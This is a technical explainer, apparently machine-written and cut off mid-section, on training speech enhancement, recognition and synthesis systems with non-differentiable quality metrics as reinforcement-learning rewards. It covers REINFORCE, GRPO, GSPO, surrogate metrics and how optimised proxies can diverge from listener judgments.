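# Using non-differentiable speech and quality metrics as rewards in reinforcement learning

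## Speech and quality metrics, and why they resist gradient training

In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, a person or a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Speech engineers judge a finished system by how many words come through correctly and how good the audio sounds, but they have usually trained it on a simpler, differentiable error. Reinforcement learning lets them train directly on the measures they use to judge the system.

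The systems covered here do four jobs. Speech enhancement, or noise removal, cleans up recordings of someone talking over traffic or in an echoing room. Speech coding compresses a voice into few bits and reconstructs it at the other end, as in a phone call. Speech recognition transcribes audio into text. Speech synthesis reads text aloud, often in a voice copied from a short sample.

Neural networks now do all four, and engineers usually train them using gradients. A network has millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training compares the network's output with a correct answer, computes an error, and calculates, for each parameter, how much the error would change if that parameter changed slightly. These sensitivities make up the gradient. Training then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the process. This works only if a small change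 in a parameter produces a small change in the error.

Noise removal networks usually learn to minimize the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between the network's output and the clean recording. MSE has a gradient everywhere, but Xu, Strake and Fingscheidt (2021) point out in *Deep Noise Suppression Maximizing Non-Differentiable PESQ Mediated by a Non-Intrusive PESQNet* that a low MSE does not guarantee good perceived quality, and that in heavy noise it can leave distorted speech and unnatural-sounding residual noise. Speech recognition has a similar mismatch. Its networks learn to assign high probability to the correct text, an objective that *State-of-the-art Speech Recognition With Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2017) describes as not closely related to the word errors engineers care about.

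In reinforcement learning, the system being trained is called the policy, and it is a probability distribution over possible outputs. Given one recording, a speech recogniser might assign a probability of 0.6 to one transcript and 0.1 to another. The reward is the number that training is meant to increase. A reward that stands in for what people actually want is called a proxy, and nearly every reward in speech is one. *DNSMOS* (Reddy, Gopal and Cutler, 2020) uses the word "proxy" for automatic quality metrics, which stand in for listeners' opinions.

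### Asking listeners

Listening tests are still the most reliable way to measure audio quality, according to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) standard *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015). *A New Generation of Perceptually Based Speech Quality Measurements* (Hollier, 2005) describes the simplest kind, in which a panel rates each clip from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). The average rating is the mean opinion score (MOS). In variants, listeners compare two clips or judge how closely a synthetic voice resembles the real speaker.

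The 2015 standard covers a more elaborate test, MUSHRA, short for "multi stimulus test with hidden reference and anchor". The listener switches freely between several versions of the same clip, about ten seconds long, and rates each on a slider from 0 to 100. One unlabelled version is the untouched original. Two more are anchors, copies with everything above 3.5 kHz or 7 kHz filtered out, which help keep the scale steady. To screen out careless listeners, ITU drops anyone who scores the hidden original below 90 on more than 15% of the clips. The standard calls for trained listeners and suggests that 20 are often enough when the test is tightly controlled. MUSHRA is meant for systems with plainly audible faults, so it may well be the wrong test if most scores are above 80.

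Listening tests take time. For *TTSDS2*, Minixhofer, Klejch and Bell (2025) recruited 200 listeners to compare 20 synthesis systems, paid each of them 10 dollars for about half an hour, and collected 11,846 ratings. Reinforcement learning scores several outputs for every update and makes thousands of updates, so listeners cannot supply the rewards during training. In *Attacking UTMOS*, Huang and Toda (2026) judged this impractical even for optimisation runs of 50 steps. Researchers therefore use automatic metrics instead.

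### The automatic metrics

| Metric | Input | Original purpose | Clean recording needed? | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word error rate (WER), character error rate (CER) | A transcript and the correct text | Recognition | No, but the correct text is | 0 upwards, lower is better |
| SI-SDR | Processed and clean audio | Source separation and noise removal | Yes | Decibels, no upper limit |
| PESQ | Processed and clean audio | Telephone networks and speech codecs | Yes | −0.5 to 4.5 (1.04 to 4.64 in the wideband version) |
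| STOI, ESTOI | Processed and clean audio | Predicting how much listeners understand | Yes | Roughly 0 to 1 |
| DNSMOS | Processed audio | Comparing noise removers | No | 1 to 5 |
| NISQA | Processed audio | Faults in communication networks | No | 1 to 5 |
| UTMOS | Processed audio | Synthetic and converted voices | No | 1 to 5 |

WER starts by lining up two texts with as few edits as possible. It then counts substituted words (S), deleted words (D) and inserted words (I), and divides by the number of words N in the correct text:

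WER = (S + D + I) / N

A transcript full of invented words can therefore score above 1. CER is the same calculation over characters. A noise remover or a synthesiser produces no text, so a recogniser has to transcribe its audio first, and the score includes the recogniser's errors as well as the system's.

SI-SDR, the scale-invariant signal-to-distortion ratio, is the closest of these to plain MSE. With s for the clean signal and ŝ for the output,

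SI-SDR = 10 log₁₀( ‖αs‖² / ‖αs − ŝ‖² ), where α = (s·ŝ) / ‖s‖²

The factor α rescales the clean signal to fit the output as closely as possible, and the remainder counts as distortion. If the distortion has a hundredth of the energy of the rescaled speech, the score is 20 decibels. Le Roux, Wisdom and colleagues (2018) proposed SI-SDR in *SDR* because researchers were misusing an older ratio and getting misleading results. The rescaling also prevents a network from improving its score just by changing the volume, which *Voice Signal Processing for Machine Learning. The Case of Speaker Isolation* (2024) notes is possible under an ordinary signal-to-noise ratio. SI-SDR has a gradient, and engineers train on it directly. But it doesn't model hearing, and one brief glitch can drag down the score of a whole clip.

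PESQ, the perceptual evaluation of speech quality, models hearing. According to Hollier, who helped develop it, the algorithm first brings the clean and processed recordings to a standard listening level and filters both to imitate a telephone handset. It then aligns them in time, since a network may have delayed parts of the call. An auditory transform converts each signal into roughly the loudness pattern an ear would register, allowing for steady differences in tone and gain. The difference between the two patterns is the disturbance. PESQ tries to realign stretches where the disturbance is suspiciously large. Finally, it pools the disturbance over frequency and time into two numbers and maps them to a predicted MOS.

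The ITU made *Perceptual evaluation of speech quality (PESQ)* a standard for narrow-band telephony in 2001, then deleted it as out of date in January 2024 in favour of a successor, POLQA. Noise-removal researchers mostly kept using PESQ. In *The PESQetarian*, De Oliveira, Welker and colleagues (2024) still call it the de facto standard of their field.

Quality differs from intelligibility, since a listener can understand every word of a recording that sounds bad. STOI (short-time objective intelligibility) estimates intelligibility. It splits the processed speech and the clean original into frequency bands and measures, over short stretches, how closely the energy in each band rises and falls with the original. *An evaluation of intrusive instrumental intelligibility metrics* (2017) explains that an extended version, ESTOI, was developed because STOI performs poorly when the noise level fluctuates.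 ESTOI correlates whole short-time spectra instead, so it can capture the moments when clean speech is audible through gaps in the noise.

DNSMOS, NISQA and UTMOS are MOS predictors, neural networks trained on large collections of rated clips to predict the rating of a new one. They need no clean recording for comparison, so they work on real calls, where none exists. The later version of DNSMOS (Reddy, Gopal and Cutler, 2021, *DNSMOS P.835*) learned from about 30,000 clips, most of them the output of some 40 noise-removal systems, and gives separate scores for the speech, the background and the whole. NISQA (Mittag, Naderi and colleagues, 2021, *NISQA*) gives an overall score and four diagnostic scores, for noisiness, coloration, discontinuity and loudness. UTMOS learned from the output of 187 synthesis and voice-conversion systems and gives a single score.

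### A word error rate that will not move

Suppose the correct text is "please shut the door", which has four words. A noise remover cleans the recording, and a recogniser transcribes the result. The recogniser gives each of the first three words a probability close to 1. For the last word, it gives "door" probability p and "drawer" probability 1 − p, and it outputs the more likely word.

If we adjust one of the noise remover's parameters in small steps, in a direction that slightly blurs the end of the sentence, the audio changes at every step and p falls from 0.90 to 0.70 to 0.51. The transcript does not change, so the WER stays at 0. One more step takes p to 0.49, the recogniser prints "drawer", and the WER jumps to 1/4, or 0.25. Any further blurring of that word leaves the WER at 0.25.

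As a function of the parameter, the WER is constant except for a single jump. Its slope is zero on both sides of the jump and undefined at the jump itself. A training method whose steps are proportional to the slope therefore leaves the parameter unchanged, even at p = 0.49, where a tiny change would correct the word. Averaging over a thousand sentences produces more and smaller jumps, but the WER is still flat between them. "Non-differentiable" is therefore slightly misleading. *Differentiation of Blackbox Combinatorial Solvers* (2019) points out that the gradient of any function with this shape exists almost everywhere but is zero.

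The recogniser computed a smooth quantity, the probability p of the correct word, but discarded it when it picked a word. The usual training loss for recognisers keeps p by adding −ln p for each correct word. This term falls from 0.67 at p = 0.51 to 0.11 at p = 0.90, which gives training a gradient to follow. But it keeps falling after the word is right, reaching 0.01 at p = 0.99. A network can therefore lower its loss by becoming more certain of words it already gets right, without making fewer mistakes.

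### What "non-differentiable" covers

People use the one word for several difficulties, and these call for different remedies.

The discrete choices that cause the difficulty in the "door" example can occur in the system as well as in the metric. Many recent synthesisers work like language models. They pick a sequence of tokens from the fixed vocabulary of a neural audio codec, such as EnCodec, and a decoder turns the tokens into sound. Swapping one token for another is as abrupt as swapping "door" for "drawer", so the gradient cannot pass through the token choice even if the metric is smooth.

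PESQ has a different problem. Its inputs and output are continuous, but the procedure in between includes searches and decisions, such as finding the delay or marking a bad stretch for realignment. Fu, Liao and Tsao (2019), in *Learning with Learned Loss Function*, call it "non-fully differentiable". Programmers can rewrite such steps. The version of PESQ that de Oliveira and colleagues used for training omits time alignment, on the grounds that a noise remover's output is already aligned with the clean recording, and replaces part of the level adjustment with a simpler filter. Training therefore optimizes a close approximation of PESQ. Rewritten metrics like this one, and networks that learn to imitate a metric, are called surrogates.

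Some metrics run on remote servers. Reddy and colleagues released DNSMOS P.835 as a service on Microsoft's Azure cloud that takes audio and returns scores. A neural network computes the scores, so a gradient exists, but users of the service can't access it.

PESQ also gives only one score for a whole utterance. Nine seconds of audio at 16,000 samples a second contains 144,000 samples, and a bad score doesn't show whether a click at the start or a muffled word at the end was to blame. A single score is a problem only when the gradient is missing. SI-SDR gives one number per clip too, but its gradient has an entry for every sample.

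The slowness of some metrics is an engineering problem. A WER reward for speech synthesis, for example, requires running a full recogniser on every candidate clip. Using gradients instead also takes engineering work. *A Fully Differentiable Beam Search Decoder* (2019) shows that gradients can pass through the search a recogniser uses to choose its words, but it describes an efficient implementation as tricky, and a tenfold speedup required a custom version.

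Reinforcement learning needs only the metric's score, so it can use metrics that involve discrete choices, contain steps that are hard to differentiate, or run as closed services. It still has only a single score to learn from for each output. Slow metrics become a bigger problem, because reinforcement learning has to score many outputs to learn what a gradient would provide in one pass.

MOS predictors are an exception because they are neural networks and can be differentiated. Huang and Toda backpropagated the gradient of UTMOS to the raw waveform, and also through an EnCodec decoder to the continuous values behind its tokens. They list published systems that use such predictors as a training loss and others that use them as a reward. Treating UTMOS as a black box is therefore a choice, and it can be a reasonable one, since the synthesiser may pick discrete tokens or the engineers may want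 to combine UTMOS with WER, which has no useful gradient. When a paper applies reinforcement learning to UTMOS on the grounds of non-differentiability, that reason can apply to the synthesiser but not to UTMOS itself.

### A training signal and a worthwhile target

The discussion so far has covered how to get a training signal from a metric. Deciding whether the metric is worth maximising is a separate and harder problem.

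Metrics are usually validated by their correlation with listeners' ratings, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. For overall quality, DNSMOS P.835 reached 0.98 across 17 noise removers, but that figure compares averages over 850 clips per system. A reward has to score clips one at a time, and on single clips Reddy and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82. Although part of the gap comes from inconsistent listener ratings (two rounds of ratings of the same clips agree only at about 0.7 to 0.8), the policy still learns from the noisy single-clip score.

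A metric's correlation with listeners' ratings can also drop sharply on speech unlike the data it was built for. UTMOS had a correlation above 0.9 in the contest it was built for. When Minixhofer and colleagues ranked their 20 recent synthesis systems, its correlation with MOS was 0.51 on clean audiobook speech and −0.12 on speech modelled on YouTube recordings. PESQ, which was not designed for synthesis, had a correlation of 0.01 on the audiobooks. This test is hard because many of those systems are close to human quality and small differences decide the ranking, but anyone training a good synthesiser today would be working in that same range. UTMOS is also less reliable on accented speech. In *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?* (2026), its correlations with listeners' ratings of 400 utterances ranged from 0.24 to 0.51.

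A better gradient does not fix these problems. De Oliveira and colleagues trained a noise-removal model on a differentiable version of PESQ, so gradients could pass directly from the metric to the network. The model's PESQ score was high enough to appear state of the art, but ten audio experts rated its output below the original noisy recordings.

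## How a system can be trained on a score that has no gradient

In the "door" example, the WER was flat because the recogniser always printed the more likely word. Suppose it picks the last word at random, "door" with probability p and "drawer" with probability 1 − p. A single transcript still has a WER of 0 or 0.25, but the average over many transcripts is 0.25(1 − p), which falls smoothly from 0.125 at p = 0.5 to 0.025 at p = 0.9. Reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities to lower this average, so it needs a system that makes random choices with known probabilities.

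### The policy gradient

Let x be the input (a noisy recording, say), y an output and R(y) its reward. A policy with parameters θ produces y with probability π_θ(y|x), so its expected reward is

J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y|x) R(y)

The sum runs over every possible output, and for continuous outputs it becomes an integral. The parameters appear only in π_θ. R(y) is a fixed number for each output, whether it comes from a formula, a listener or a remote server, so differentiating with respect to θ leaves it alone:

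∇J(θ) = Σ_y R(y) ∇π_θ(y|x)

Nobody can add up this sum directly, because even one second of audio has far too many possible versions. Sampling can't estimate it yet either, since the terms have no probabilities in front of them and the sum is not an average. The log-derivative identity fixes this. The derivative of ln π is ∇π / π, so ∇π = π ∇ln π, and

∇J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y|x) R(y) ∇ln π_θ(y|x) = E[ R(y) ∇ln π_θ(y|x) ]

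where E means the average over the policy's own outputs. Training can estimate that average by sampling K outputs, scoring each one and computing

∇J(θ) ≈ (1/K) Σ_k R(y_k) ∇ln π_θ(y_k|x)

The factor ∇ln π_θ(y_k|x) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make output y_k more likely. Ordinary backpropagation computes it, as it does when a recogniser learns from a correct transcript, but with the policy's own output in place of the transcript. The reward only sets the size and sign of the step.

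In *DNN-based Source Enhancement to Increase Objective Sound Quality Assessment Score*, Koizumi, Niwa and colleagues (2018) used this derivation to train a noise remover on PESQ. They assumed that the score varies smoothly with the audio, but the steps above don't need that assumption, so the method works equally well for WER. Engineers have long trained recognisers on expected word errors in much the same way.

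### Noise and baselines

REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm built on this formula, samples outputs, scores them and takes a step in the direction of the estimated gradient. The estimate is correct on average, but any single estimate can be far from the true gradient.

The "door" example shows how far a single-sample estimate can fall from the true gradient. Suppose the reward is 1 − WER, p = 0.9, and a single parameter z controls p through the logistic curve p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Then ∇ln p is 1 − p = 0.1 and ∇ln(1 − p) is −p = −0.9. Nine times in ten the recogniser prints "door", earns a reward of 1 and gives an estimate of 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. One time in ten it prints "drawer", earns 0.75 and gives 0.75 × (−0.9) = −0.675. The average is 0.0225, which is the true gradient, but the standard deviation is about 0.23, roughly ten times larger. The "drawer" sample moves z in the wrong direction, because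 any positive reward makes the sampled output more likely.

Subtracting a constant b, called a baseline, from every reward removes much of this noise. It doesn't change the average, because the extra term is

b · E[∇ln π_θ(y|x)] = b Σ_y ∇π_θ(y|x) = b ∇ Σ_y π_θ(y|x) = b ∇1 = 0

Probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero, and subtracting a constant b from every reward leaves the average gradient unchanged. If b is the mean reward, 0.975, the "door" sample gives 0.025 × 0.1 = 0.0025 and the "drawer" sample gives −0.225 × (−0.9) = 0.2025. The average is still 0.0225, but the standard deviation falls to 0.06, and both samples now give a gradient in the right direction.

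Speech needs a separate baseline for each recording. In Koizumi and colleagues' test set, the unprocessed recordings averaged a PESQ of 1.27 when the speech was 6 decibels weaker than the noise and 2.64 when it was 12 decibels stronger. With a single baseline, training would mostly reward the policy for receiving an easy recording. Koizumi and colleagues therefore drew 20 versions of each recording and subtracted their average score from each version's score. Strictly speaking, a baseline shouldn't include the sample it is compared with, but with K samples, including it only multiplies the expected gradient by 1 − 1/K (a 5% reduction here) and leaves its direction unchanged.

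### GRPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), for years the standard algorithm for training language models by reinforcement, gets its baseline from a second network that predicts the reward. That network is usually about as large as the policy, and training depends on its predictions being reliable. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, does without it. GRPO samples a group of outputs for the same input and uses the group's average as the baseline, as Koizumi's method did, but it also divides by the group's standard deviation:

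A_i = (R_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

A_i is the group-relative advantage of output i. Suppose the recogniser produces four transcripts of "please shut the door", and the reward is minus the WER:

| Sampled transcript | WER | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| please shut the door | 0 | 0 | +1.41 |
| please shut the drawer | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| please shot the door | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
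| please shot the drawer | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.41 |

The mean reward is −0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.177, so the perfect transcript gets 0.25 / 0.177 = 1.41. Training makes the perfect transcript more likely and the worst one less likely. The two transcripts with one error contribute nothing because their reward equals the mean.

If all four transcripts had the same WER, every difference from the mean would be zero and the group would give no signal. The standard deviation would also be zero, so dividing by it would be undefined. This happens when a recording is so easy that every sample is right, or so hard that every sample is equally wrong. *FLOWSE-GRPO* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), which applies GRPO to noise removal, discards such groups.

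Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the differences. Four clips with DNSMOS scores of 3.40, 3.41, 3.41 and 3.42 get the same advantages as the four transcripts above, although listeners could not be expected to hear the difference between the clips. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this bias of the method, which makes advantages larger when the scores in a group differ little. If a predictor is only moderately accurate on single clips, GRPO can amplify its errors.

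GRPO has two further parts. Generating and scoring outputs is slow, so engineers often make several updates from one batch of samples, and after the first update those samples come from an outdated policy. For each token (a word piece, or a unit of audio), GRPO computes the ratio

r = π_θ(token) / π_old(token)

which compares the token's present probability with its probability at the time of sampling. Training then maximises the following quantity, averaged over the tokens of each output and over the group:

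min( r A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ) − β KL

The clip function keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token had a probability of 0.50 when the policy sampled it. If the token's advantage is positive, the first term stops growing once the probability passes 0.60, so its gradient is zero and the batch can't raise the probability further. If the advantage is negative, the batch can't lower the probability past 0.40. Taking the minimum ensures that clipping never blocks a correction when earlier updates have moved the probability the wrong way. *DeepSeekMath* made only one update per batch of samples, in which case r is 1 and clipping has no effect, while Wang's noise remover was trained with four updates per batch.

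The last term is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from a reference policy, usually a frozen copy of the system from before reinforcement learning. GRPO estimates it for each token as

π_ref / π_θ − ln(π_ref / π_θ) − 1

which is zero when the two probabilities agree and positive otherwise. A token that has gone from 0.50 to 0.60 costs about 0.016, multiplied by the weight β (0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*). The penalty takes no account of quality. It makes large departures from the original system expensive, whether or not they improve the sound.

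### GSPO

The reward belongs to a whole output, but GRPO's ratio belongs to a single token. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that this mismatch makes GRPO unstable on long outputs. Reweighting samples by such a ratio corrects for an outdated policy only on average, over many samples from the same distribution, and GRPO has just one sample at each token position. The ratios therefore mostly add noise, and the noise builds up with length. Their method, GSPO, computes the group-relative advantage in the same way but uses one ratio for the whole output:

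s = ( π_θ(y|x) / π_old(y|x) )^(1/|y|)

where |y| is the number of tokens. This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. GSPO weights every token in an output equally, and clipping keeps or drops the whole output.

Because averaging pulls s very close to 1, the clipping range must be very narrow. Zheng and colleagues let s fall up to 0.0003 below 1 or rise up to 0.0004 above it, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 in their GRPO runs. GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO, yet the model trained with it learned faster on mathematics and programming problems.

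Other researchers dispute the explanation. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that GSPO's ratio is not an exact correction either, because the exponent 1/|y| reduces variance but adds bias. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested GSPO with and without the ratio as a weight, keeping the clipping in both runs, and the learning curves mostly overlapped. This preliminary result covers one model and one set of mathematics problems, but it suggests that the benefit comes from the clipping, which limits large updates.

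Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Speech Enhancement Language Models with Perceptual Rewards*, applied GSPO to noise removal, citing its stability. Their published formula omits the exponent from the ratio, which they clip at 0.2. If each of 250 tokens becomes 0.1% more likely, the ratio is 1.28 without the exponent, so the output is clipped, but 1.001 with it, so the output is not. They report no GRPO run for comparison, so the evidence that GSPO is more stable still comes from work on text.

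### Making a deterministic system random

All of this requires a probability for each output, which some systems already provide. A noise remover or synthesiser that works like a language model assigns a probability to every audio token. Berdoz and colleagues sample the tokens at random to get several cleaned versions of one recording. For each version, the log-probabilities of the tokens add up to ln π.

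A conventional noise remover has no such probabilities. It computes a mask, which is a number between 0 and 1 for each moment and frequency, and multiplies the recording's spectrum by the mask to suppress the noisy parts. The same recording always produces the same mask. Koizumi and his co-workers first had the network choose from a fixed set of ready-made masks. Their 2018 method makes the mask itself random. The network outputs a mask and a variance at each point, which together define a Gaussian distribution over the cleaned spectrum. During training, a spectrum is drawn at random from this distribution, and the method then finds the mask that comes closest to producing it. This second step is necessary because the random spectrum can differ from the recording in phase, and a mask can only change loudness. To keep the samples close to the network's best guess, only about 5% of the points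 take a random value, and no point moves by more than 0.05.

Flow-matching systems need a different trick. They begin with random noise and turn it into clean speech over a handful of steps, ten in the system of Wang and colleagues, with a network computing the direction of each step. Different starting noise gives different results, but every step after that is deterministic, so there is no probability to raise or lower. Wang and colleagues add fresh noise to a step:

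next state = computed mean + σ √Δt · (random Gaussian noise)

where Δt is the step length and σ sets the noise level. Each step now has a Gaussian probability with a known mean and spread, and its logarithm is easy to differentiate. A correction to the mean keeps the overall distribution of outputs the same as before, at least in theory, where the steps are infinitely small. During training only two of the early steps are random. The remaining steps stay deterministic and receive no updates, which makes training cheaper.

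### One score for thousands of choices

In Koizumi's system the frames are 16 milliseconds apart, so ten seconds of speech has 625 frames with 257 frequencies each, or about 160,000 mask values. If 5% of those values are random, a single PESQ score covers about 8,000 changes. REINFORCE can't use that one score to separate the changes that helped from those that didn't, so it makes all of them more likely or all of them less likely.

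Averaging over samples slowly corrects this. In the table of transcripts, "please" appears in all four samples. The perfect transcript pushes it up by 1.41 and the worst one pushes it down by 1.41, so the two cancel. The perfect transcript also pushes "door" up, and the other transcript containing "door" has no effect on it, while "drawer" is only pushed down. Averaging therefore keeps the useful differences and cancels irrelevant ones, but with 8,000 choices and 20 samples the cancellation is far from complete, and quadrupling the number of samples only halves the noise.

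GRPO doesn't solve this problem. As *FIPO* (2026) notes, it gives every token in an output the same advantage regardless of what the token contributed, whereas PPO's second network can supply a separate signal for each token. GSPO is coarser still. According to *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026), its single ratio further obscures the contribution of individual tokens. One remedy in mathematics is to score each reasoning step separately, which worked better in *DeepSeekMath* than scoring only the final answer. There is no obvious equivalent for PESQ, which pools its disturbances over the whole clip. WER is more promising, because aligning the two texts already shows which words are wrong, but a reward equal to the total WER discards that information.

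### What sampling costs

Koizumi's method scored 20 versions of each of 10 utterances per update for 10,000 updates, a total of two million PESQ calculations. This took two days on one graphics card and one processor of the time. Wang's noise remover generated 720 candidates for every four updates and scored each with three metrics. Its main run of 5,000 updates therefore scored about 900,000 candidates. The systems of Berdoz and colleagues trained on a single graphics card in 10 hours with one metric and 22 hours with three.

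These amounts are manageable, but they depend on small groups. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers to every question, while Berdoz and colleagues sampled 4 outputs per recording and Wang and colleagues 10. A mean and a standard deviation from four samples are rough estimates. Text also takes less computation to score. *Training a Compact, Strong, and Realistic Text-to-Speech Model* (2026) explains that a speech synthesis system has to turn every sample into audio before anything can score it.

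### Surrogates: rewriting or imitating the metric

The alternative is to replace the metric with a differentiable surrogate and train on its gradient. One backward pass then gives a separate signal for every mask value or audio sample, so they no longer share credit for a single score. However, training optimizes the surrogate's score, which may differ from the metric's.

Some surrogates are hand-written simplifications of a metric, and Xu and colleagues review several. Martín-Doñas and colleagues' differentiable approximation of PESQ gave better quality than MSE alone, but no better than a simpler loss that weights errors by their audibility. A differentiable STOI gave no significant gain in STOI over ordinary MSE training. Fu and colleagues trained the same noise remover once on MSE and once on the approximate PESQ. The average PESQ barely changed (2.47 against 2.48), while STOI fell from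 0.85 to 0.81. A more faithful approximation can do much better on the metric itself, as the high PESQ scores of de Oliveira and colleagues' model show.

A neural network can also learn to imitate the metric from examples. In the same work, Fu and colleagues trained a network called Quality-Net to predict PESQ from processed and clean speech, using noisy recordings and the output of an existing noise remover. They then froze Quality-Net and attached it to the end of the noise remover they wanted to improve. PESQ rose from 2.53 to 2.71 on a standard test set, and 15 listeners in a separate test preferred the result to that of MSE training.

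The gains lasted only a few iterations, after which Quality-Net's predictions kept rising while the true PESQ fell. As the noise remover changed, it began to produce audio unlike anything in Quality-Net's training data, and Quality-Net's predictions for that audio were wrong. Because training follows the surrogate's gradient, it moves the noise remover towards audio that the surrogate overrates. Quality-Net also learned to match PESQ's values, but the noise remover learns from Quality-Net's gradient, which can point the wrong way even when the values are accurate. Fu and colleagues limited how steeply Quality-Net's predictions could change, which raised PESQ on their validation data but did not prevent the decline.

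*MetricGAN* (Fu, Liao and colleagues, 2019) dealt with this by retraining the surrogate throughout training. In each round, the noise remover processes some recordings, the real metric scores them, and the surrogate learns to predict those scores. The noise remover then follows the updated surrogate's gradient towards the best possible score. The surrogate only needs to be accurate near the noise remover's current output, where new scores keep correcting it.

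The same experiments also tested a policy-gradient method, so they are one of the few comparisons of the two approaches. Average PESQ was 2.03 with ordinary training, 2.10 with the policy gradient and 2.13 with MetricGAN. STOI was 0.753 with ordinary training, but fell to 0.743 with the policy gradient and rose to 0.760 with MetricGAN. However, this policy gradient added random noise to the network's parameters instead of sampling its outputs, and Fu and colleagues found it very sensitive to its settings. The result is therefore weak evidence about Koizumi's method, and weaker evidence about GRPO.

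MetricGAN's training was still erratic in its early stages. Kawanaka, Koizumi and colleagues (2020), in *Stable Training of DNN for Speech Enhancement*, traced this partly to the surrogate's training examples. The surrogate was trained on the scores of clean speech and of the current output but not of the noisy input, so it had no examples showing which direction was worse. They added the noisy input's score. They also trained the noise remover on a signal error first, switched to a simpler optimiser, and gave the surrogate batches twice as large as the noise remover's. PESQ then rose steadily in three runs with different random seeds and reached 2.93, against 2.86 for MetricGAN. The predicted rating for background noise was much worse than MetricGAN's, at 2.64 against 3.18, which they attributed to training on PESQ alone.

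Xu and colleagues' surrogate, PESQNet, predicts PESQ without a clean recording, so in principle it can guide training on real calls. They alternate between training the noise remover and PESQNet, as in MetricGAN, and keep the MSE as part of the noise remover's loss. PESQ was about 0.1 higher on synthetic mixtures, and DNSMOS was 0.03 higher on real recordings, than with MSE training alone. These gains are modest, but the starting system was already strong.

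Training with a retrained surrogate still requires the real metric, but less often. Kawanaka's schedule involves scoring 100 new outputs and then updating the noise remover 20 times. That is five scores per update, compared with 200 in Koizumi's method. However, the surrogate is a second network that engineers have to train and keep accurate.

### Differentiable rewards for speech synthesis

In speech synthesis, neither the choice of tokens nor the metric is differentiable. Gao, Du and Zhang (2025) address both problems with DiffRO, described in *Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system*. They train a recogniser that takes audio tokens rather than sound as input, and use the log-probability it assigns to the intended text as the reward, a differentiable substitute for WER.

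DiffRO uses the Gumbel-Softmax technique to pass the gradient through the token choice. The system adds Gumbel noise to each token's log-probability and picks the token with the highest total, which is equivalent to sampling a token. When computing the gradient, it treats the pick as a smooth weighted average of all the tokens. This gives an approximate gradient that reaches every token. *CosyVoice 3* (2025), a synthesis system trained with DiffRO, keeps the KL penalty to hold the policy near its starting point, and *HPRO* (2026) uses the same technique for emotional speech.

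DiffRO's surrogate scores tokens before they are turned into sound, so its scores can differ from those of the finished audio. On English, the recogniser that takes tokens as input had a word error rate of 11.3%, against 8.7% for a comparable one that takes audio. The gap is far larger for sound quality. When Gao and colleagues deliberately trained a system towards a MOS of 2, the surrogate's estimate from the tokens was 2.20, but DNSMOS gave the finished audio 3.77. The later stages that turn tokens into sound had been trained on clean speech, and they removed most of the degradation that the surrogate had detected in the tokens.

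*Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared DiffRO with GRPO on one synthesiser. WER on Chinese fell from 4.28% to 3.42% with DiffRO and to 3.71% with GRPO. GRPO's results deteriorated rapidly after about 1,500 steps, while DiffRO's remained stable. GRPO also has to turn tokens into audio, which took up the largest share of each training step. But GRPO can reward anything a program can compute, such as the length of the clip, whereas DiffRO needs a neural network for every quality it rewards. Combining the two methods gave a slightly lower WER of 3.38% once Gao and colleagues restricted DiffRO's gradient to samples with a positive group-relative advantage. Without that restriction, the gradient also came from faulty samples that repeated tokens and never stopped, and the combined method did worse on English than no reinforcement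 learning.

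## What theory predicts when a stand-in measure is optimised

Policy gradients and surrogates both optimise a single metric, but engineers care about several. For example, an engineer who trains a noise-removal model on PESQ also wants the words to stay intelligible and listeners to like the result. At first, whether these unrewarded measures improve depends on the angle between their gradients and the gradient of the reward.

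### The angle between two measures

Take a system with two parameters. At its present setting the rewarded metric has gradient a = (1, 0), so raising the first parameter raises the metric and the second parameter has no effect on it. A measure that nobody rewards has gradient b. A small step of length η along a changes that measure by approximately

η (a·b) / ‖a‖ = η ‖b‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between a and b. A step of 0.1 raises the reward by 0.1 whatever b is, but its effect on the other measure varies:

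| b | Angle | Change in the reward | Change in the other measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 45° | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| (0, 1) | 90° | +0.1 | 0 |
| (−0.5, 1) | 117° | +0.1 | −0.05 |

An engineer who watches only the reward can't tell these cases apart. The formula also holds for millions of parameters, and it covers WER because a policy gradient is the gradient of the average score. Before training, engineers could estimate the gradients of the reward and a held-out metric and predict whether that metric will rise or fall. The first few updates would test the prediction.

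It holds only for small steps, because b changes as the system moves. Suppose the other measure is x + y − x², where the two parameters, x and y, both start at zero. Then b starts at (1, 1), as in the first row of the table. Moving along a changes the measure by x − x², which peaks at x = 0.5, returns to zero at x = 1 and is negative after that.

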